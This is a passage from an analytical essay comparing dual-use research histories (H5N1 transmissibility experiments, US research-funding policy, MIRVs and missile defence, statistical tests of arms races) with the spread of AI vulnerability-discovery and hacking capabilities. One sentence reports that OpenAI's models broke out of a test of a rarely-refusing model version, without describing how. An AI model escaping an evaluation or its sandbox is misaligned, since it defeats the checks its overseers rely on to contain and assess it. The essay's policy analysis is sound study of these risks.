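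Supporters expected the work to help health authorities look for the same mutations in wild viruses and help manufacturers prepare vaccines against the most worrying strains. The results also showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which some virologists had doubted. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch answered that surveillance was too patchy to give much warning and that the same mutation could have different effects in different strains. They also thought safer experiments could provide most of the information vaccine makers needed. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later used findings from this kind of research to assess natural strains. The research therefore helped surveillance, but it is hard to identify a decision that depended on it.

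In December 2011 the American biosecurity advisory board asked both teams to leave important details out of their papers. In January 2012 influenza researchers began a voluntary pause that was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, the advisory board changed its position in March, and both papers had appeared in full by June. American policy has changed direction several times since the experiments.

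| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies must review the research they fund on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for possible misuse |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, after accidents in federal laboratories |
| December 2017 | The pause ends, and the health department starts reviewing such experiments before funding them |
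| May 2024 | The White House issues a broader policy, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a new pause and gives officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy |

Officials missed the last of these deadlines, which fell in September 2025.

The date such a virus appeared in nature is a rough guide to when one would have existed without the experiments. In 2024 researchers found that a strain from an infected Texas dairy worker could spread through the air between some ferrets. By that measure, the experiments produced such a virus about 13 years early. But another laboratory might have done the same work within a few years, so these two teams could have sped it up by much less. The acceleration has caused no known harm, because nobody is known to have released or misused either team's virus.

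AI testers do something similar when they evaluate a version of a model that almost never refuses requests, and in July OpenAI's models broke out of such a test. But others can use AI results more easily. Repeating the H5N1 experiments would take an expert team and an expensive secure laboratory, even with the published papers, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a published model. The training methods behind the model also need no physical materials.

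### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. American analysts suspected that a second system, near Tallinn, could also shoot down missiles, although it was designed to shoot down aircraft. The United States developed MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. It deployed them on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s.

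MIRVs defeat a missile defence because they let an attacker add warheads without building more missiles. If a country has 100 interceptors that each reliably destroy one warhead, it can stop an attack by 100 single-warhead missiles. If each missile carries three warheads, as on the American Minuteman III, 200 warheads get through, and the defender would need 200 more interceptors to stop them.

Herbert York, a former Pentagon director of research and engineering, made the best-known case that missile defence drove this change. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), he described how fear of a Soviet defence led the United States to develop MIRVs. These threatened missiles in their silos, which gave both countries a new reason to want defences. New weapons took so long to develop that planners had to respond to what the other side might build, so even a system they had misidentified could cause a reaction.

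Ted Greenwood, a political scientist, examined the American decisions more closely in *Making the MIRV* (1975) and found several causes. Missile defence was an important one, but military planners also wanted to hit more targets, and engineers had already learned to release several satellites from one rocket. Officials who disagreed about nuclear strategy could all find a reason to support the programme.

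The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allows a rough test of York's claim. It limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. A single American submarine, with 16 missiles carrying about ten warheads each, could overwhelm a defence of that size. If missile defence had been the only reason for MIRVs, both countries should have lost interest in them. Instead, the United States went on to complete a force of 550 Minuteman IIIs, and the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs after signing the treaty.

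Greenwood's explanation fits these events better. York may still have been right about how the programme began, because by 1972 the United States had already paid for much of it, and the treaty did not restrict MIRVs. The Soviet decision looks more like imitation. Zilinskas cites interviews in which former Soviet planners named MIRVs among the technologies where their country followed the American lead.

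The comparison between missile defence and cyber defence fails for software patches. An attacker can exhaust a supply of interceptors by launching more warheads, but can't defeat a correct patch by repeating the same attack. Intrusion detection is closer to missile defence, because an attacker can overwhelm security staff with false alarms.

### Testing for arms races with statistics

A single case cannot show whether rivals usually respond to each other, so economists have fitted Richardson's equations to the military budgets of many pairs of countries. They have mostly found no stable response. In 1981 Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found that domestic politics and economics explained American, Soviet and Chinese spending better than rivals' budgets did. Even for Greece and Turkey, which seem to be in an obvious arms race, studies reach different conclusions depending on the period and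 method.

Budgets are a crude measure, however. Forty years of annual budgets provide few observations, and Western analysts had to estimate what the Soviet Union spent. A country can also switch to a more dangerous weapon without spending more. American military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell in the early 1970s as the Vietnam War ended, while the number of warheads on American missiles rose steeply. A test based on total spending would have missed this growth in warheads, which was the most important part of the competition.

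The result can also depend on the definition of an arms race. Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers and reported in 1979 that 23 of the 28 preceded by an arms race had led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. In 1983, Paul Diehl used a different definition and, unlike Wallace, did not count each pair of countries in a world war as a separate case. He found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war.

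### How far the cases carry over to AI

AI hacking skill spreads faster than any of the older capabilities did, and more organisations control it.

| Case | Who controlled the capability | How fast others could copy it | Could outsiders tell defence from attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A government | Over years, with the help of foreign publications | Rarely |
| American biodefence | Government and university laboratories | Slowly, unless an insider took material | For vaccines, but not for threat assessment |
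| H5N1 research | A few expert teams | Slowly, and only with expertise and a secure laboratory | Not from the experiment itself |
| Multiple warheads | Two governments | In about five years | Mostly |
| AI vulnerability discovery and exploits | Several companies, then anyone with an open model | In about five months | For patches, but not for discovery |

The speed of copying strengthens an argument Bostrom made about military research. If a leading country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new ones faster brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening its lead. Suppose open models always match the best closed model after five months. If a company develops a hacking skill in January instead of July, attackers get it in June instead of December. Defenders still have a five-month head start, but lose half a year in which they could have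 replaced old software or hired more staff. The lag might not stay fixed, though, and a leader that slowed down could be overtaken.

Limits are also harder to negotiate for AI than for missile defence. The 1972 treaty involved two governments that could photograph each other's radars and launch sites from space. An agreement on AI hacking skill would have to cover companies in several countries, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its owner is training. The missile case is therefore stronger evidence that rivals react to each other than that a treaty could stop them from doing so.

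These cases all became well known because something went wrong or seemed about to go wrong. Looking for warnings that led to restraint would produce different examples. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after the United States ended its own, although both governments had spent decades thinking about the same weapons.
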